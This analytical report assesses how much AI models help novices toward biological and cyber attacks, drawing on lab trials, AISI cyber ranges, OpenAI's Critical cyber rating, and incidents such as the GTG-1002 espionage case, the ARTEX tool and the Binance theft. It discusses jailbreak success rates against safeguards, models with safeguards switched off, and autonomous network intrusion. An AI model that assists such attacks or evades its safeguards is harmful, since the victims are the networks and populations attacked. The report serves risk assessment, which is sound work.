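Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people from the Boston area, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half were studying some kind of biology. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using language models.

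Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. These tasks stood in for the work of making a virus. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who marked the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

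Before the trial, the researchers registered their main measure of success, which was finishing the three central tasks (the cells, the DNA and the virus).

| Outcome | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three central tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| What the researchers had assumed for this when planning | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| What outside experts and forecasters had predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
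| Finished the cell task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Finished the cell task, counting only people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The two groups did about equally well on the main measure, with slightly more people finishing without a model than with one. The forecasters had expected models to more than double the success rate. They had also expected about twice as many people to finish without a model as actually did.

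The models helped most with the cell task. People who had them succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant among all participants (*p* = 0.059) but was significant among regular attenders (*p* = 0.025). This was one of several comparisons, so that difference might be due to chance, but speed and number of attempts also favored the people with models.

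More than half of the people without a model completed the cell task with nobody teaching them. The task had looked like the purest test of tacit knowledge, because it depends on working cleanly and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The result surprised the researchers, and it supports Jia and colleagues on how quickly novices can pick up basic skills. But so many people failed the opening task, which only involved measuring liquid, that on the second day the researchers introduced an easier standard for moving on. The DNA and virus tasks were also much harder than the researchers had expected from their pilot tests and from consulting specialists.

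Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models came to think the models were helping them less, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. A video can show how a skilled person holds a tool, which may be the closest thing online to an in-person mentor. Participants who used the models more heavily did no better on the cell task than those who used them lightly.

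Participants' conditions were easier than a real attacker's in some ways. They received a working laboratory, didn't have to buy anything, and did the stages separately instead of carrying their own product from one to the next. Conditions were harder in other ways, because participants could study only during sessions and had eight weeks, while a committed person might take a year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

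### How a null result can hide a modest benefit

People have cited the Active Site trial as evidence both that models help novices and that they don't. Hong and colleagues report that models "did not substantially increase" the completion of complex procedures, but also that they brought a modest benefit. These statements are compatible, partly because only nine of the 153 participants finished the central tasks, too few for the trial to detect anything but a very large effect.

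If models raised a novice's chance of finishing by about a third, from 6.6% to 8.7%, groups of this size would average six or seven finishers in the model group and five in the internet group. With numbers so small, the model group would still have fewer finishers than the internet group in about a quarter of such trials. The plausible range for the true ratio was 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large reduction and more than a doubling.

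Completion rates are also a crude measure of whether advice helps, because they miss partial progress. Suppose novice bakers try to make a wedding cake. Most of those with a tutor on the telephone might get as far as the icing, while most of those with only a cookbook give up at the sponge. If hardly anyone in either group finishes, a judge will have to compare how far the bakers got to see that the tutor helped.

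Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the model group than of the comparison group reached each step except the last one in the DNA task. This count overstates the evidence because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has also reached the first five, so a group that starts better will tend to stay ahead for several steps. The researchers' statistical model of progress is a fairer summary. They used it to estimate the probability that language models helped people get further, which was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

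After the trial, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks into one estimate, which makes better use of the data because people who failed with the virus may still have succeeded with the cells. By this estimate, a novice with models would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% *credible interval* was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that if the assumptions of the calculation are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is in that range. The estimated probability that models help at all was 85.5%, which leaves about one chance in seven that they make no difference or do harm.

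The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered beforehand. However, they got similar overall estimates from several other versions of the calculation. Mid-2025 models probably helped novices somewhat in the laboratory, though much less than with on-screen tasks. The interval includes the doubling that Amodei described but makes a tripling unlikely. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because his was for the success of a whole attack and this one is for a single laboratory task. How much a 1.4-fold gain would matter depends on how many people try.

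Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between quiz results and laboratory results. Experts phrase quiz questions precisely, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work, though the models could read images and a picture would often have been the quickest way to get help. Better-trained users might have benefited more.

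### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

The low success rate on the DNA task looked like strong support for the tacit-knowledge argument. Participants first worked out on a computer what to combine and how, then did the work at the bench. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the trial's records counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed. It seemed that the models had helped enough with the planning and that participants then failed because they lacked bench experience.

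In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published an analysis of the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many people had asked for the right materials along with several wrong ones, and had then used the wrong ones. Judging by each person's last attempt, only 33 of the 60 had chosen the right materials, and four of those had used them in a way that couldn't work. That left 29 people with a workable plan. Since 12 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%, instead of the 21% that the original count implied.

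Many of the failures therefore happened in the planning, and the models often gave wrong advice. These failures support the tacit-knowledge argument as evidence that novices don't recognise bad advice, but not as evidence that they lack manual skill. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who had one, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12.

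That is an upper estimate because the 29 people with a workable plan weren't a random sample. They may have been more careful or able than the others, and so better at lab work too. Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledge this, accepting that nobody can know whether the others would have made a hands-on mistake if their plans had been sound.

Using the last attempt also pushes the figure up, because a participant who started with a good plan, carried it out badly and then switched to a bad one would count as having a wrong plan. With only 29 people, the statistical margin of error is wide, at roughly 26% to 59%. Even if 41% is right, 17 of the 29 people had a workable plan and still failed. Some may have run out of time, but a lack of hands-on skill is a likely reason for many of the failures.

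Rodriguez and colleagues don't report the same recount for the group without models, and having it would help a good deal. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, though people with models made their first request sooner. If the group without models also chose the wrong materials, bad planning held both groups back, and the models' shortcoming was that they didn't fix it.

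Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle vague or badly written questions much better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. This is plausible, because planning is what language models do best in this work, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that novices often fail to get the best out of a model. But Rodriguez and colleagues are predicting how people will perform from a comparison of the advice that models gave. The Active Site participants also had trouble at stages where better planning wouldn't have helped.

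The analysts work in biosecurity, and SecureBio published its essay on the "myth" of the tacit-knowledge barrier nine days before this analysis. That doesn't make the recount wrong, and they explain their method, but someone with no stake in the argument should check the notebooks too.

No trial of novices working in a laboratory with 2026 models seems to have been published yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, described "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI raises the real risk, partly because such studies are difficult to run. If 6.6% of novices finish without a model and twice as many finish with one, a successor to the Active Site trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Easier tasks or a longer trial would reduce that number, since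 more people would finish.

The trial would also take time. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, the results appeared in February 2026, and the analysis of their conversations came out that November. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends running one or a few very large trials, finding exactly where AI helped, and turning those moments into tests that developers can repeat cheaply on every new model. These tests would be useful only if they predicted laboratory results, which existing on-screen tests have so far predicted badly.

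## Whether cyberattack follows the same reasoning

Breaking into a computer network doesn't require keeping cells alive or buying anything that a supplier might refuse to sell. Anyone with a laptop and an internet connection can try, so most of the obstacles that novices met in the laboratory trials are absent. If modest help to many people can cause a catastrophe in any field, cyberattack seems a likely one. Yet Amodei, who makes that argument about biology, considers cyberattack less dangerous than biological attack.

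### What changes without a laboratory

The modest-help argument is stronger for cyberattacks because they don't require a laboratory. A command does the same thing whether a beginner or an expert types it, and there is no DNA supplier to refuse an order. Lack of knowledge therefore accounts for a larger share of failures, so a tutor who supplies that knowledge raises the overall chance of success more.

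Feedback is also much faster than in biology. A biologist may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed, but a faulty program usually stops at once with an error message. A novice can show the message to a chatbot, and a model connected to the computer can read it and try again on its own. Wrong advice, which misled many people in the Active Site trial, may then waste a few minutes instead of two weeks. Some failures give no immediate sign, however. For example, an intruder who has set off an alarm may not find out until the defenders act.

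Attack tools are files that are free to copy, so one skilled person can equip thousands of others, which nobody can do with a virologist's judgement. But people with little skill were downloading other people's attack tools long before chatbots, so the baseline risk was already higher than in biology. One person can also attack many targets. If someone tries a thousand networks and has an independent one in a thousand chance with each (an invented figure), the chance of getting into at least one is about 63%. In the formula from the modest-help argument, *n* is then the number of attempts, which a handful of people can make large.

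Defenders have the same tools. A software company can send all its customers a patch in a day, and the patch stops every attack that relied on the flaw it fixes, whereas a vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

The last difference weakens the argument most. Victims of a cyberattack can often restore their systems from backups, so one success usually does temporary harm to one victim. The premise that a single success is enough holds only for self-spreading malware or an attack on something that a great many people depend on.

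### Meta's trial in 2024

The 2024 evidence on cyberattack was as reassuring as the evidence on biology. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) describes a trial that Meta ran with 62 of its own staff. Half specialized in attacking computer systems, and the others had technical backgrounds but weren't security experts. Each volunteer spent an hour on a simulated hacking challenge without a model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B, the largest Llama 3 model. The researchers recorded how many phases of the attack each person finished and how long each phase took.

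Novices finished 22% more phases with the model and saved about nine minutes on each. Experts finished 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. Neither change in phases completed was statistically significant, and no novice finished either challenge. One experienced volunteer said the AI was as bad at the challenges as they were.

Everybody used the model in the second hour, so whatever they had learned in the first hour improved their results with the model. Giving half of the volunteers the model first would have controlled for this. But some volunteers may have had to hurry if the second session ran into their meetings. Wan and colleagues also warn that the trial could detect only large effects, so the novices' 22% gain may well have been real.

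They also tested the model alone, in 85 runs of a simulated ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The model could survey the target, but every attempt to break in failed. They knew of no evidence at the time that any AI system was better than ordinary tools and manual work at finding and exploiting flaws in full-sized programs. They acknowledged that they had not tried the more elaborate set-ups a skilled attacker might build around a model.

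Consistent with these results, Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that the marginal risk was low, partly because automated flaw-finding seemed to favour defenders. They complained, fairly at the time, that *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and others, gave no evidence that open models had contributed to any cybersecurity incident by helping people write malicious software.

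### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that a group the company calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code, its programming assistant, for spying. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and attributed it with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), Anthropic said the model had carried out 80 to 90% of the work of the intrusions.

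The 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and outsiders couldn't see the conversations behind it. It is also unclear what is being counted. An intrusion involves many small, routine tasks and a few hard decisions, so a model could do nine-tenths of the tasks without making any of the decisions. The figure of thirty is also the number of targets, not the number of successful break-ins.

Even taken at face value, the case provides little evidence about novices. A state-sponsored group already has skilled people, and the model saved them labour. Lentzos and others expect the same effect in biology.

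### Three simulated networks

Doubts about Anthropic's figures matter less now, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since measured what models can do unaided. It builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

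| Reported | Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones: company network, weak defences | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower: industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy: company network, hardened | GPT-5.6 Sol | No attempt succeeded |
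| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run succeeded |

The May figures come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish alone. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both did substantially better than either trend predicted.

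Mythos Preview wasn't unique for long. In May, the security specialist Bruce Schneier pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that AISI had found GPT-5.5, which was on general release, about as good as Mythos at finding flaws. He also noted an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well but needed more guidance from its user, so the user's skill still made a difference with the weaker model.

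AISI had warned in April that its ranges were easier than real networks, because nobody defended them and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. To address part of this problem, it spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps on a new range, Zero Energy, which had much stronger protections and no planted route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models got in without human help. With no known route to follow, they ran experiments on the network and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

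According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be its fastest run.

AISI lists several reasons for caution. It had switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automatic protection software but no human defenders. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, the systems lacked the latest security updates, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks today.

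AISI nonetheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or a human guiding the model might improve them. Both descriptions can be right, because the models can probably do more than this against an undefended network, and nobody knows how they would do against an alert security team. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

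### The Critical level

In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

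Astra scored 100% on a test of attacks using known flaws. OpenAI suspected that material from the test had leaked into the model's training, so it built a new one from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported. When specialists set it to work on a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system, it broke the security of both.

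OpenAI was judging its own product, as developers were in the 2025 biology warnings, but its evidence was more direct. A working attack on a real browser demonstrates the harmful ability, whereas a good score on a virology quiz is a proxy for it. AISI's result on Zero Energy also provides independent support, at least for attacks on networks.

OpenAI requires safeguards on a model rated Critical even during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It also limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, about six in ten people who made ten different attempts would get at least one answer. OpenAI relies on monitoring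 accounts to catch people who keep trying.

### When the model does the work

Meta's trial measured how much better people did with a model's help, whereas in AISI's ranges the model worked without a user. In the baking example, this is the difference between a tutor on the telephone and a bakery that delivers. Researchers could still compare people who can order from the bakery with people who have a cookbook, and they would find an enormous uplift. But the first group would only have to place an order, so it would hardly matter whether they were novices or experts.

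Standard uplift studies can also miss this kind of ability completely. Meta gave its volunteers an hour, which would usually produce nothing with GPT-6.2 Astra against a target like Zero Energy, because the median run takes more than 15 hours. Making people work through a chat window also keeps the slowest part of the system, the person, in place. Zhang and colleagues found in biology that models working alone often beat novices using them, and the effect is likely to be larger where the model can act as well as advise.

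Once a user can delegate the work, it is more useful to measure the cost of a successful attack, the strength of the defences it can overcome, and how often safeguards stop the request. AISI now reports the first two, although it didn't measure how much the models it tested would help a human attacker. The definition of the Critical level likewise describes what a model can do from a general goal, without mentioning the user's skill, whereas OpenAI's High level in biology still depends on what a model does for a novice.

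Skill still matters. Somebody has to choose a target, know what is worth stealing, turn stolen data into money and avoid arrest, and AISI expects that a person steering the model would get better results. But the least skilled people have the most to gain from delegation.

Delegation also complicates the question of whether catastrophe requires more than expert-level assistance. Human specialists often find unknown flaws in software, so a model that finds them isn't necessarily doing anything they can't. But delegation changes how much expert work one person can buy. A thousand AI agents working all night for a few hundred dollars each could do things no human team has done, even if each is only as good as a competent professional.

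### What attackers have done so far

On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free program that connects to a language model of the user's choice and carries out several stages of an intrusion by itself. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that attackers have used it since at least August against targets that include banks, governments, energy companies and health services. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI said ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. The security company CrowdStrike said a Chinese group had used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.

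The alert also contains the evidence that Kapoor and colleagues found missing in 2024. Attackers could connect ARTEX to the best closed models, but the FBI found that most used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's open-weight Flash models. These are cheap and capable, and the FBI saw few safeguards in them. ARTEX's developer withdrew the program on 8 October after reports of abuse, but others already had copies, and it is still spreading.

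Some of the damage is smaller than the headlines suggest. One attack went through a backup services supplier with more than 2,250 customer organisations. The Vanguard USA says the attackers gained access to those customers, but Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) describes attempts to sign in, which may have failed. In South Korea, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions, which is serious but not unusual for data theft.

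WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) describes a breach of Canada's system for export permits, an attack that took some British welfare and pensions services offline, and another on the European Commission. Canada's system was running again three days after officials found the breach. The Commission detected the attack on 22 October and had restored most of the affected applications by 19 November. Canadian officials said many of the techniques and weaknesses were well known, and that AI mainly helped attackers find and use them faster.

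People can easily blame AI for failures it may not have caused. In the same week as the FBI's alert, Microsoft's office software failed, American aviation authorities grounded flights for hours and several large banks had problems. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking any of these to the program.

The alert's claim about people with minimal expertise has less evidence to support it than its other claims. The groups investigators have identified are mostly professionals. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that Microsoft has seen hackers linked to China and North Korea using ARTEX. Amateurs may be using it too and attracting less attention, but public evidence so far mostly shows capable groups working faster.

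### The largest theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The previous record, a theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, was $1.5 billion. The FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft.

It is unclear how much AI contributed to the Binance hack. Analysts quoted the next day in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) saw no sign that AI was involved. Binance released a preliminary report a few days later. According to Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack*, the attackers had used the company's own internal AI tool to reach two engineers' computers. They had also spent months deceiving employees, which a patient group could have done in 2020.

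Joshua Saxe, one of the researchers behind Meta's 2024 trial, now runs technology at a security firm. He told Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, in *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era*, that North Korea could have carried out the hack before AI, but that "many more actors can attempt this kind of thing now". This is a sensible judgement about marginal risk, though it is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement.

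### Is any of this catastrophic?

None of these attacks comes close to causing the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would count as catastrophic here. Reaching even $200 billion would take more than thirty thefts the size of Binance's. Other companies froze nearly $3 billion of the stolen money, and Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. Theft also transfers money rather than destroying it, though it still harms the victims. The Binance loss would pass the $1 billion mark in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, but that is a low threshold for catastrophe.

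Officials reported interrupted services and possible data loss from the attacks on governments, but no deaths. So far, then, AI-aided cyberattack is a costly and growing crime problem.

The forecasts are gloomier. The European Union's cybersecurity service expects attacks to become more frequent, faster and more likely to succeed. AISI sees no evidence that the acceleration in models' abilities will slow down, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, says the world has reached a "tipping point". Eswar Prasad, an economist at Cornell, expects larger attacks on cryptocurrency firms. None of these forecasts includes a figure for the worst case. More attacks of the present kind would do a great deal of damage over a year, but probably would not cause a single disaster.

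A disaster would need something different, such as disabling a product or service that thousands of organisations share, or damaging equipment that keeps people alive. AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates an attack on industrial machinery. Mythos Preview failed to finish it in April but succeeded in three of ten attempts by May. However, the range had only seven steps, and a real power station or water plant also has operators who can take manual control.

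Repair may also be harder in a large attack than in past ones. Canada restored one system in three days with the help of specialists. Legal 500 warns that in busy periods companies may struggle to find such specialists quickly, since many victims need the same few firms. If a thousand hospitals and banks lost their systems in the same week, most would have to wait for help, and hospital patients could die in the meantime. Whether damage can be repaired in time therefore depends on how many victims there are at once, and automated tools increase that number. Some damage can't be reversed at all, such as the loss of 67,000 people's personal information.

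For now, the case for a cyber catastrophe rests on extrapolation. The worry is reasonable, and more AI capability has been measured in cyberattack than in biology, but there is less evidence that a single attacker could kill thousands with a cyberattack than with a biological weapon.

### Do defenders gain more?

Optimists about defence can still point out, as Kapoor and colleagues did in 2024, that defenders have better access to their own systems than intruders do. A company can also search its software for flaws before releasing it. OpenAI is reporting the two previously unknown flaws that Astra found to the software's maintainers. AISI expects AI to bring "game-changing improvements in defence". Haigh says that the tools and standards that would protect the UK already exist, and that using them has become urgent.

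The difficulty is that someone still has to fix a flaw after it is found. Gonçalo Magalhães, who works for the security firm Immunefi, told The National that AI has made "finding weaknesses cheap, while fixing them still runs at human speed". Seger and her co-authors similarly argued in 2023 that whether publication helps defenders depends on how many people will work on a remedy and how easy it is to make and distribute. Canada's officials said that attackers mostly used known weaknesses, so in many of these cases a remedy probably existed but nobody had applied it.

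Attackers can also tolerate mistakes better than defenders. A failed intrusion costs them a few dollars, and they can try the next target, while a hospital that lets an automated tool alter its systems risks breaking something that patients need. Safeguards can add to the imbalance. OpenAI expects Astra's protections to interfere with some legitimate security work at first, but an attacker with a free open-weight model does not face this obstacle. Amazon's security researchers found attackers stealing access to AI models and using it to search for more access.

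Both sides are probably right about different organisations. Large software companies with good engineers should gain, because they can find and repair flaws faster. A small town council with one technician and a ten-year-old server is worse off, because it must now repair flaws "within hours, not days", as Haigh advises, or take the affected systems offline. The FBI seems to share that concern. Otto (2026) reports in *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* that on 1 December the bureau began a 90-day campaign to help organisations defend themselves against fast intrusions.

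The balance may improve once defenders have fixed the old flaws, but new software brings new ones, and defenders have little time. AISI found that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, between January and April 2027 anyone will become able to download a model with roughly GPT-6 Astra's abilities and remove its safeguards.

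## How many people would try, and what extra help adds to the risk

Laboratory trials and cyber ranges measure how much AI adds to what a person can do. The danger to everyone else also depends on how many people make a serious attempt and how much harm each success does. A simple formula combines the three:

expected harm per year = serious attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

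*Expected harm* is an average over many years, and nothing may happen in most of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people a year make a serious attempt and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. On average, one attack then succeeds every 100 years. If AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the gain Hong and colleagues estimated for novices at a typical laboratory task, one succeeds about every 71 years. If AI also triples the number of attempts, one succeeds about every 24 years. If each success kills 100,000 people, the average rises from 1,000 deaths a year to 1,400 with the higher chance of success, and to 4,200 with the extra attempts as well.

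In this example the extra attempts matter much more than the extra skill. No uplift trial can measure them, because researchers recruit the participants.

### Success as a chain of steps

The table splits the invented 0.1% into five steps, whose chances multiply. The first two depend on knowledge.

| Step | No AI | Perfect help with the knowledge steps | 1.4 times better at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
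| Understanding the task | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Planning it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Getting materials | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Doing the practical work | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Carrying out the attack | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Whole attack | 0.1% | 0.4% | about 0.54% |

A tutor could at most quadruple the attacker's chance of success, even by answering every question perfectly. A model that helped a little at every step would raise that chance slightly more.

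Sceptics who rely on this kind of model have to assume that most attackers already manage the knowledge steps and that AI can't help with the rest. If the chances of success at understanding and planning were 0.1 and 0.2 instead, perfect help with both would make overall success fifty times as likely. People who think modest help is enough have to assume that lack of knowledge stops most attackers, that AI's help extends to the practical steps, or that more people will try.

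Multiplying the pass rates also assumes that attackers who pass one step are no more likely than average to pass the next. Suppose that ten attackers in a hundred are skilled enough to pass every step and the other ninety fail every step. Each step then has a 10% pass rate, so multiplying the rates for two steps gives a 1% chance of passing both, when the true figure is 10%. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the policy research group GovAI, gives the example of a surgeon who has succeeded at ten operations, who is probably good at the job and so more likely than average to succeed at the eleventh.

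This correlation makes attacks more likely than the simple chain suggests, but it also reduces how much AI adds to the risk. People who need a chatbot to get through the early steps are, on average, less able than those who get through unaided, so more of them will fail later. For this reason, Righetti keeps the later steps as hard as before in his AI scenario, even though he assumes the model also helps with planning.

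### What attackers have managed so far

Righetti gathers several counts of past attempts. One database lists 581 attempts by terrorists to get a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, of which 263 succeeded. For biological weapons, 26 of 130 attempts succeeded. A different study found 14 terrorist groups or individuals with an interest in biological weapons during the twentieth century, eight of whom acquired one. The success rate for biological weapons is therefore 20% or 57%, depending on the source and what it counted as an attempt.

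Obtaining a biological agent has rarely led to many deaths. Righetti cites a review that found biological terrorism killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, five of them in the anthrax letter attacks.

Aum Shinrikyo's attacks and the anthrax letters fell short of catastrophe for different reasons. Aum had the intent, a trained virologist and about $60 million (in recent prices) for its weapons programmes. It tried several times to make biological agents, then gave up and made sarin. Righetti reports that dirty production conditions may have ruined one of the agents, and that attempts to spread it also failed. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the letters case, had the skill and access that Aum lacked, but the letters contained about 1/20,000 of the anthrax in an official US scenario for a mass attack on a city.

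Most terrorists haven't wanted a contagious weapon. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person and so are less likely to kill their own supporters. Lone attackers have usually chosen simpler plots. The record therefore contains very few people who tried to do what Amodei and Esvelt fear, so we can't use it to estimate how often such people would succeed.

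The absence of any epidemic caused by terrorists is weak evidence too. If the chance of one were 0.15% a year, we would see none in fifty years about 93% of the time. At 1% a year, we would still see none about 60% of the time. Fifty years without one makes a risk of 6% a year very unlikely, since the chance of seeing none would then be under 5%, but it hardly helps us choose between the smaller figures that people argue about.

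### Two cases that involve chatbots

In November 2025 Indian police arrested a doctor from Hyderabad and two other men over an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison from castor beans. According to Business Standard's *NIA takes over Gujarat ricin terror plot case from ATS* (2026), officials said the doctor had done research, bought equipment and begun the first stage of processing. Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* reports that the National Investigation Agency (NIA), which took over the case in January 2026, alleges that handlers linked to Islamic State promised the doctor a senior position and that he turned his home into a laboratory.

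The doctor's lawyer denies this. He told The Indian Express (*From invisible life to national probe*) that a stranger had lured his client into a business making castor oil and never told him to extract ricin, and that police had found no ricin on the doctor.

The claim that the suspects used chatbots comes from Digi24. The NIA's statement on the charge sheet, as Hindustan Times quotes it, covers handlers, money, guns and recruitment, and doesn't mention a chatbot. Even if the doctor consulted one, nobody has shown that it gave him anything he couldn't have found with a search engine. The agency says his handlers also supplied the motive, so a chatbot would have been helping with a plan that already existed.

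People made ricin long before chatbots existed, and the Indian Express notes that nobody has ever caused mass casualties with it. The case is therefore weak evidence about catastrophic misuse, whatever the court decides.

Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* (2026) describes a case even further from a catastrophe. In a California lawsuit against OpenAI, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. If the claim is true, the case is serious, but it is an ordinary crime with one intended victim, and even a hundred like it would be little evidence about the chance of an epidemic.

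### Righetti's conversion of test results into deaths

The record is so thin that any numerical estimate has to be built from its components. Righetti asked how many expected deaths a given result in an uplift trial would imply. He considered only "lone wolf" attacks, in which up to five people release an engineered virus without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. This definition excludes Aum, which was too large.

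He breaks the formula into six factors. The first four are how many people have the money and education, what share of them could make a known virus in a working laboratory, what share of those would overcome practical obstacles such as getting materials and avoiding the police, and how many would try in a given year. The last two are the chance that a release causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths and the number of deaths if it does. He drew his estimates from past cases, interviews, surveys and comparisons with other kinds of events.

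His AI scenario assumes a model that has passed two tests. In a controlled trial, it enables an extra ten in every hundred people with science or engineering degrees to make a flu virus in a laboratory within three months. It also enables such people to write attack plans that score 7 out of 9 on RAND's scale, about twice the average for RAND's teams that had only the internet. This is expert-level assistance because the virus and the methods are already known.

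| | Biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience | People with science or engineering degrees | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus, without and with AI | 20%, 40% | 1%, 11% | 0.1%, 1% |
| Would then overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million people, without and with AI | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.01, 0.02 |

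Righetti's summary tables label the figures in the third row as the share of attackers who would still be "caught or stopped", but the figures fit his calculation only as success rates.

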